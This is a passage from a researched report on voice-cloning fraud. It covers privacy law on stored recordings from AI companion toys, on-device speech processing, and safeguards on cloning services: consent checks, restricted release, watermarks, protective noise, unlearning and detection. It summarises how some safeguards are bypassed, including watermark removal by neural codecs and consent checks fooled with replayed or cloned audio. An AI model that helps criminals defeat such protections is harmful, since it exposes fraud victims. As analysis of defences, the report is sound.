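A 30-day limit protects people who have stopped using the product but does almost nothing for active users. To protect them, the company has to delete recordings within hours, or preferably as soon as it has answered. Even if BIPA's three-year limit covered recordings, it would help only people who had stopped using a product long ago. The children's rule is potentially far stronger, because a recording made to answer a child's question has served its purpose once the toy answers.

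The calculation assumes a single theft. An intruder who stayed on the server for a month could copy each new recording before the company deleted it, so quick deletion works best when the company also notices intruders quickly. Deletion also has to include backups and copies held by outside companies, and a regulator will usually check whether it does only after a complaint or a leak.

### Consent, delay and public audio

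Consent is the easiest way around most of these rules. In Illinois, a companion maker can lawfully collect voiceprints if it writes a clear notice and gets a signature. Many users will agree without much thought, particularly if the product does not work otherwise. Their consent does not make the recordings any harder to steal if someone later breaks in.

Maryland's approach is better in this respect, but it depends on how a company defines its product. If a company sells a toy as a friend that recognizes each child by voice, it can argue that voiceprints are strictly necessary, but it would have more trouble arguing that the toy needs last year's recordings. A necessity rule therefore limits the storage of old recordings more effectively than it limits features that require new ones.

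Enforcement has also been slow. ZwillGen reports that Facebook introduced Tag Suggestions in 2011 and retired it in 2021, but Texas did not sue until 2022 and settled in 2024. CPO Magazine reports that the disputed Instagram feature stayed in place until November 2021, six years after the start of the period covered by that settlement. In the Siri and Google Assistant cases, a judge gave final approval to the settlements ten years or more after the start of the periods they covered. During that time, a leak could have exposed recordings that the companies arguably should never have kept.

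Part of the delay comes from limits on who may sue. MediaPost's *Google To Pay $1.375 Billion To Resolve Texas Privacy Battle* notes that only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, which carries penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The office did not enforce it for over a decade, while private lawyers in Illinois brought many cases under a law with smaller penalties. EFF concludes that consumers need their own right to sue. Private suits can also be slow, as the Facebook case took almost six years, but they do not depend on one official's priorities.

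The threat of BIPA lawsuits in Illinois is now weaker. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect settlements to shrink after the appeals court applied the limit on BIPA damages to older cases. A company with millions of Illinois users might still face billions of dollars in claims. A small toy maker with 2,000 Illinois customers would likely owe at most $2 million for each kind of claim for a negligent violation, plus legal fees, and may be unable to pay even that.

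Data minimization also doesn't remove audio that is already public, so it helps most when a person has no public recordings. BIPA can apply to a company that processes public material, as the Clearview litigation shows, but the photos Clearview collected are still on the websites it took them from.

Data-minimization rules reduce what thieves can steal from a toy maker's server, even though thieves ignore privacy law, because the rules bind the toy maker, which regulators can locate and penalize. Minimization does not stop criminals who collect the data themselves, like the GoldPickaxe gang with its fake government apps.

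Deleting recordings also makes it harder to improve speech recognition. Companies could pay a smaller group of volunteers to provide recordings, as research projects do, though these might be less varied than speech from millions of homes.

### Processing speech on the device

A company can avoid most questions about deletion by never receiving the audio. A speaker or toy that processes speech on the device keeps the last few seconds of audio in its own memory while it listens for the wake word. A speech recognition model on its chip then turns the user's request into text, and new audio overwrites the old. The device answers with its own small language model or sends the text to a larger model on a server.

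Either version removes the recording from the company's server. A thief who wanted voices to clone would have to break into millions of devices separately instead of copying one collection, and would find only seconds of speech on each. But if the text goes to a server, the private facts in it can still leak.

Processing speech on the device is practical, at least for short commands. Apple has handled most Siri speech this way on newer iPhones since 2021. Owners of some Echo speakers could choose something similar until March 2025, when Amazon withdrew the option because it wanted the cloud's greater computing power for a more capable Alexa. Limited computing power is a bigger problem for a maker of cheap plush toys, because a chip that can reliably recognize a child's speech adds to the price of every toy.

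Amazon's decision also shows that a company can remove this protection with a software update. Customers who bought an Echo partly for its local processing could only accept the change or stop using the device. A rule like Maryland's might prevent this if a regulator could show that local processing worked well enough, because it would then be hard to argue that sending audio to the company was necessary.

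BIPA gives companies some reason to keep biometric data on the device, though courts have not settled how much. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Chicago ruled for Samsung in a suit by phone and tablet users. According to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*, the users had not plausibly alleged that Samsung has their data. A companion maker whose toys stored voiceprints only on the device could make the same argument.

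Apple has had less success with a similar design. Its Photos app sorts pictures by face on the phone, but Illinois users are suing over the scans. Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, reports that the same appeals court declined to hear Apple's challenge to the class, so the case can continue. No court has found Apple liable. If one did, a company could owe damages for scans that it says never left its customers' phones, and companion makers would have less legal reason to pay for the extra chip.

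## Tests of technical limits on voice synthesis

Technical limits on voice synthesis act on the cloning tool or the finished audio, wherever the sample came from. They might therefore help people whose voices are already public, whom deleting stored recordings does not protect. Developers have tried consent checks, restricted release, watermarks, protections that make a voice hard to copy, and software that detects synthetic speech.

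### Consent checks

The weakest consent check is a box that the customer ticks to say the speaker has agreed. In a stronger check, the speaker reads a set sentence aloud, and software compares that voice with the voice in the sample. A thief who had only recordings from a companion toy would fail the stronger check, because the recordings would almost never include the set sentence.

In early 2025, researchers at Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, tried to clone a colleague's voice on six services using publicly available audio. Brookman (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that they easily cloned the voice on four of the six. NBC Miami reports the prices and how the two stricter services fared.

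| Service | Consent step in early 2025 | What the testers found | Price of a clone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | Tick a box | Cloned easily | $5 |
| Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Tick a box or make a similar declaration | Cloned easily | Free |
| Resemble AI | Record the voice live | Accepted a recording played from a computer | $1 |
| Descript | Record a specific consent statement | Hard to falsify without another cloning service | Free |

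Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* counts four services that failed to take basic steps. NBC counts five with easily bypassed safeguards because it includes Resemble AI. Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript also require only a name, an email address or both to open an account. Consumer Reports wants cloning companies to collect credit card details so that investigators can trace a fraudulent clip to a customer.

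A criminal might get past even Descript's check by cloning the consent statement on a less careful service. Software that compares voices may not detect the clone, as the scores of the Turkish system Alania-2 suggested. But a criminal who can already clone the voice elsewhere has little reason to use Descript, so this gap matters mainly if Descript makes better clones.

Nobody appears to have repeated the test on all six services, but at least two have changed since. Speechify now shows users a script to read. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which UCLA law students prepared, Speechify does not check whether users read it. They can say anything, or upload a file instead, and then tick a box. The students also had cloned and ready-made voices read known scam messages, including one from a supposed grandchild who needs bail, and Speechify blocked none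 of them.

These are allegations in a complaint to regulators, although anyone with an account could check most of them. Cloning on Speechify's Studio service officially requires a plan advertised at $19 a month but billed annually at $228, which might put off some criminals. However, the complaint calls the company's prices relatively affordable compared with what a scam can earn, and it alleges that users can get around some of the paywalls.

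ElevenLabs has made more promising changes, at least on paper. Its *Strengthening and protecting elections* describes a "Voice CAPTCHA" that compares an uploaded sample with a live recording of the user reading a newly generated script. The company also screens uploads against a list of politicians, celebrities and other well-known people whose voices customers may not clone. That list does little to protect users of AI companions, who are normally private people.

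ElevenLabs does not say which of its cloning products use the live check, or how often the check stops someone. In an April 2026 letter, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company how many attempts at cloning without consent it had detected, and how many of those it had noticed only after the clone existed (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Outsiders would need such figures to judge whether the check works better than a tick box.

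### Restricted release

A company can also limit who can use a cloning system. OpenAI did this with Voice Engine, which can imitate a speaker from a 15-second sample. The Japan Times (2024) reports that OpenAI had planned to offer it to as many as 100 developers but gave it to only about 10, after hearing from policymakers, educators and others.

OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* explains that Voice Engine began powering ChatGPT's spoken replies in September 2023. Two months later, developers also got access to six preset voices, each made from a professional actor's sample. OpenAI still withheld the ability to copy a voice of the customer's choice.

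The general launch never happened, according to BGR. But OpenAI now sells a similar product called "custom voices", which may or may not use the same technology. OpenAI limits cloning from a recording to eligible customers, who must go through its sales team. The speaker must record a fixed consent statement, available in 16 languages, and OpenAI rejects the request if the wording differs or if the consent recording and the voice sample come from different people. An organization can create up to 20 voices this way.

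A fraudster might be able to fake the consent statement with another tool, but would find it harder to pose as a suitable business customer. The sales team is probably the stronger barrier, then, though it also keeps out people with good reasons to clone a voice, such as those about to lose their own through illness.

Any paying developer can also have OpenAI create a new voice from a written description. The company forbids descriptions that ask for a named person or a child. Such a voice is poorly suited to imitating a particular grandson in a scam call, but a scammer could use it for the fake lawyer who speaks after him.

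OpenAI's caution limited its own contribution to fraud but probably did little to reduce the supply of voice clones. ElevenLabs and its competitors sold cloning to the public throughout this period. Microsoft also withheld VALL-E in 2023, but by 2026 anyone could download systems that clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. Restricted release can delay a technology's spread while one company is well ahead of the rest, but no company has held such a lead in voice cloning for long.

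### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in synthetic audio so that software can later recognize it as synthetic. AudioSeal, a system from researchers at Meta, is a common point of comparison. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes how it works. A neural network computes a faint signal *s* to suit the speech *x*, and adds it to the sound:

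*x*′ = *x* + *s*(*x*)

AudioSeal uses one network to add a signal to audio, and people should not be able to hear the difference between the original and the marked version. A second network, trained together with the first, estimates which parts of a clip contain the signal, so it can find a few seconds of marked synthetic speech within a longer genuine recording. The signal can also carry a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different values, enough to identify a company or a model but not each customer of a large service.

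A watermark has to survive any changes to the audio between the cloning service and the person who checks it. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) measured how often the detectors for AudioSeal and an older system, WavMark, still found the mark after compression.

| What happened to the audio | AudioSeal detected | WavMark detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAC compression, 64 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% |
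| MP3 compression, 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 96.7% |
| One neural codec, mildest of three settings | 91.0% | 0% |
| The same codec, middle setting | 76.7% | 0% |
| The same codec, strongest setting | 55.2% | 0% |
| Another neural codec with very heavy compression | 0% | 0% |

MP3 and AAC are common formats for music files and online video, and 32 kilobits per second is a low-quality setting for MP3. A neural codec is AI software that reduces speech to a series of codes and then generates new sound from them. The new sound keeps what listeners notice, mainly the words and the voice, but may lose a watermark designed to be inaudible. A criminal could use a neural codec to remove a watermark, though other users could also remove one by accident.

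In the same tests, neither detector found a watermark in any unmarked audio. A positive result from AudioSeal is therefore strong evidence that speech is synthetic, but a negative result is little evidence that it is real, because the audio may have lost its watermark or come from a system that never added one.

Newer watermarks survive more kinds of processing, but not all. The paper's design, DeltaMark, was still detectable in at least 96.5 percent of clips after the codec that AudioSeal had trouble with, but in only 6.9 percent after the heavier codec. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that AudioSeal failed against four other neural codecs. That paper's own watermarks survived a wider range of codecs after training on two very different ones, but still had trouble with reverberation and several passes through a codec.

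Reverberation matters in telephone fraud because a caller may play a voice clone through a loudspeaker into a phone, whose microphone also picks up echoes from the room. *NeuMark* (2026) reports that speeding up or slowing down the audio causes problems for every watermark it tested.

Results can also differ for the same watermark and codec. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* reports that WavMark survived the codec that reduced it to zero in the table, perhaps because the two groups used different settings. In *SoK*, the most comprehensive comparison, Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) tried 22 kinds of removal on nine watermarks, and none withstood them all.

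Even a watermark that survives a phone call is useful only if someone checks for it. ElevenLabs has begun to add SynthID, a watermark from Google DeepMind, and offers a free detector for it. Investigators can use the detector on a recording, but it doesn't help someone who has just answered the phone. A phone company could in principle check calls as they happen, if it had access to the detectors for all the major watermarks and its customers accepted the monitoring.

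### The European marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems for generating synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a form that software can read. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems that went on sale on or after August 2, 2026, had to comply from that day, and older systems had until December 2, 2026. Both dates have passed, so the requirement now covers old and new cloning services.

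Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me* explains that the later date was the only extension to Article 50 in a package of amendments that the Council of the European Union adopted on June 29. Companies do not have to mark audio that was in circulation before August 2, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The European Commission has published guidelines, and a voluntary code of practice covers methods of marking.

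The Act separately requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial, but fraudsters will ignore this. The duty on providers is more useful, because regulators can locate a cloning service and it has revenue to lose. This duty should increase the share of commercial voice clones that carry a watermark, but it has applied in full for only three days, and there is no record yet of enforcement against a cloning service.

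The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its duties, but not from this one. But the developer of an open-weight model can only supply marking software with the model. If the software adds the watermark in a separate step after the speech is generated, as AudioSeal does, someone who runs the model at home can skip that step.

### Protective noise

Protective noise is a faint change made to a recording so that cloning systems copy the voice badly. People would add it before they post a video or send a voice message. *Mitigating Unauthorized Speech Synthesis for Voice Protection* (2024) describes the usual method. Software starts with a recording *x* and adds noise *δ*:

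*x*′ = *x* + *δ*, with *δ* too faint to hear

The software tests the noisy recording on a cloning model and adjusts the noise, *δ*, until the model does as badly as possible, without changing the model. The noise works because an encoder measures details of the sound that people do not notice. The protected recording still sounds like the speaker to a listener, but the speaker vector that the encoder computes may describe someone else.

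AntiFake, developed at Washington University in St. Louis in 2023, was an early and widely reported system of this kind. Its developers measured protection rates above 95 percent against five speech synthesis systems. AntiFake was designed for systems that clone from a single clip. *SafeSpeech* (2025) also covers criminals who retrain a model on a person's recordings, which gives a closer likeness. Its software takes about 10.6 seconds to compute noise for a new speaker and can then protect that person's speech continuously. Its developers report that the protection resists attempts to remove it.

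Retests by other researchers have been less encouraging. In 2025, *De-AntiFake* tested several methods of adding protective noise to recordings and found that cleaning the recordings before cloning removed much of the protection, though the clones were still worse than those made from unprotected speech. Protective noise therefore offers some defense against careless criminals but is not reliable against determined ones.

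A person has to choose the protective noise when posting a video, and cannot change it in copies that others have already saved. A criminal can therefore wait for a new cloning system that the noise was not designed to confuse, or for better software to remove the noise. The leaked CloudPets messages have no protection, and it is too late to add any.

For companion data, the maker of the toy or app would have to add protective noise before storing a recording. This is technically plausible, but few companies are likely to want it. A company that keeps speech to improve its software needs clean recordings, and one that doesn't need recordings could delete them. Protective noise makes more sense for videos that people post themselves.

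### Models that cannot copy certain voices

Developers can also train an existing cloning model further so that it can no longer imitate particular people, a technique called speaker unlearning. *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025) introduced it for systems that clone from a short clip. When the altered model receives a sample from one of these people, it produces speech in a randomly varying voice, but it still copies everyone else. Without the randomness, the model might give all of them the same substitute voice, which would reveal whom it had been trained not to imitate.

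ElevenLabs achieves a similar effect on its own service by blocking certain voices. It screens each sample before cloning and can block another person's voice without retraining a model. Unlearning may be more useful for open-weight models, because it changes the model's parameters and a user cannot remove it by deleting a line of code. But a user who can retrain a model could probably teach it the voice again, and copies downloaded before the change would not be affected.

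Unlearning also suits celebrities better than ordinary families. To have their voice unlearned, a person would have to give a recording to every developer of a cloning model, including developers they have never heard of. For someone who has avoided public recordings, this would create several new collections that a thief might want.

### Detection

Detection software looks for synthetic speech without help from whoever made the speech. A developer trains a model on a large set of real and synthetic clips, and the model learns small differences between them. It then scores new clips, and the user decides how high a score should trigger an alarm.

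These detectors work well on speech similar to their training data, but *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) notes that they often fail on speech from synthesis systems that were not in that data. New cloning systems now appear every few weeks, so a detector can quickly become outdated.

*Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) reports a test by Podonos, a company that evaluates speech technology. Nine of the 11 detectors that were free to download classified 47.6 to 62.9 percent of clips correctly, where guessing would give 50 percent. One labeled every clip as fake. Most free detectors were trained on a 2019 dataset whose synthetic voices came from systems built in 2018 or earlier, before cloning from a few seconds of speech was common.

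The paper promotes a commercial detector made by Neural Defend, and emphasizing how badly the free detectors did helps that promotion. The paper's explanation is still plausible, and the figures come from a benchmark that Podonos published. Commercial detectors may be much better, but one that ranks first on one benchmark could do worse on the next cloning system.

According to *AUDDT* (2025), telephone calls combine compression with noise-removal software, and the collections used to test detectors often lack these effects. Compression and noise removal can each hide traces of synthesis or leave new ones in real speech. *AUDDT* brings together 31 collections so that others can test a detector on a wider range of conditions.

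*On Deepfake Voice Detection* (2025) describes a more realistic test for banks. The researchers placed calls with ordinary smartphones and either played synthetic speech through a loudspeaker or fed it directly into the call. Their collection of real-world calls contains 825 loudspeaker samples, 295 direct samples and 1,143 samples of genuine speech. It is a much better guide to fraud than clean studio clips, but it is still small, and the researchers created the synthetic callers themselves.

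People are not a reliable substitute for the software. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, listeners identified 71.2 percent of synthetic clips as fake, nearly the same share as in a similar test in 2021. They had also become more suspicious of real speech, accepting 64.1 percent of genuine clips as genuine, down from 72.7 percent.

### False alarms when clones are rare

As in the study of older volunteers' calls suggested earlier, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if it is fairly accurate. Let *π* be the share of calls that use a voice clone, *d* the share of clones that the detector catches, and *f* the share of genuine calls that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

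*πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Suppose a phone company screens 100,000 calls, 10 of which use a voice clone. A detector that catches 90 percent of clones and wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine calls would catch nine clones and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be correct. The table compares this result with those of a more precise detector and of the original detector used more selectively. All the inputs are illustrative.

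| Use of the detector | Clones per 100,000 calls | Clones caught | False alarms | Correct alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All calls, 1% of genuine calls flagged | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| All calls, 0.1% of genuine calls flagged | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Only suspicious calls, 1% of genuine calls flagged | 5,000 | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |

In the last row, the phone company or bank runs the detector only on calls that already look suspicious, such as a request for urgent payment from an unknown number. If one in 20 of those calls used a voice clone, most alarms would be correct. Banks are well placed to do this because they can consider a voice score alongside the size of a transfer and the age of the recipient's account.

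Families would have more difficulty using a detector. If a phone warned its owner about 1,000 genuine calls for every nine clones, the owner would soon ignore the warnings. It would also wrongly flag people whose speech was rare in the training data, and relatives calling on a bad line after a real accident. A detector that gives no warning could also be dangerous, because someone who trusts it may skip calling back on a saved number, a check that works whether or not the voice is synthetic.

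Watermark detectors can make far fewer false alarms. AudioSeal's detector made none in the compression tests, though such tests are too small to establish a rate as low as one in 100,000. But a watermark detector only catches clones from services that mark their output, so it would catch fewer of the criminals who plan ahead.

### Open-weight models and casual criminals

Users of open-weight cloning models can choose whether to apply these limits, so a criminal can skip the consent check and the watermark. Restricted release has no effect on a model that thousands of people have already copied. Only protective noise and detection still work to some degree, because they do not depend on the cloning tool, but both are rather unreliable.

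Running such a model also takes less skill than it used to. Hassan's letter quotes September 2025 research by the cybersecurity firm NCC Group, which found that real-time cloning was "accessible to those with even limited technical and financial means". Clark and colleagues' system, described earlier, runs on a phone. An organized gang that invests months in a fraud, as GoldFactory did, could easily find someone to set up a voice-cloning model.

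Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study, accepts that open-source software complicates matters, but Claburn reports her saying that it is still worthwhile to get American companies to protect people better. Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* quotes the study as saying that "imperfect safeguards are better than none." This argument applies to less committed criminals, such as a man with a grudge and a relative's voicemail who might use a free voice-cloning website but be put off by a consent check and a card payment.

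How much this achieves depends on two things that nobody has measured. Let *s* be the share of cloned-voice frauds that use popular services, and *b* the share of those criminals who would give up if the services blocked them. Strict limits would then prevent

*s* × *b*

of all cloned-voice frauds. If half of the frauds used popular services and half of those criminals gave up, the limits would prevent a quarter. If nine in ten criminals simply switched to another tool, they would prevent only 5 percent. As open-weight models get easier to use, *b* will probably fall.

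Evidence about *s* is thin. The best-documented case is a January 2024 robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire voters to stay home from the primary. Brookman says that a political consultant and a magician made it with ElevenLabs. Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024) reports that ElevenLabs' detector gave an 84 percent match after the security firm Pindrop had cleaned up the audio. The consultant later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine.

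Siwei Lyu, a deepfake specialist at the University at Buffalo, told Bloomberg News that he tries ElevenLabs' detector early when tracing a fake because so many people use the company's software. His account is useful, but it comes from one expert and is nearly three years old. It may also reflect which fakes are easiest to trace, because a popular service keeps account records and can detect its own output, while a model on a private computer leaves no such records.

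Nobody has publicly named the tool used in the frauds for money described earlier, or in a case described in Hassan's letter. In that case, a New York man went to prison for taking about $20,000 from three New Hampshire families. The victims said they had heard AI imitations of their relatives. Prosecutors can win a conviction for that kind of fraud without showing which software made the voice, or whether any did.

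Traceability may be the best reason to keep pressing the popular services, because payment details and a record of generated clips can help police even when a criminal has gotten around a consent check. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has asked the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* describes a petition for similar action across the industry. Both requests rely mainly on existing consumer protection law, so regulators could act without a new statute.

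Reducing the number of voice clones would not reduce distress scams by the same amount, because an accomplice can sob into the phone instead. Limits on synthesis matter more when the imitation has to convince the listener for longer, as when a scammer poses as a chief executive to an employee who speaks to that executive every week, or when software compares the voice with a stored voiceprint.
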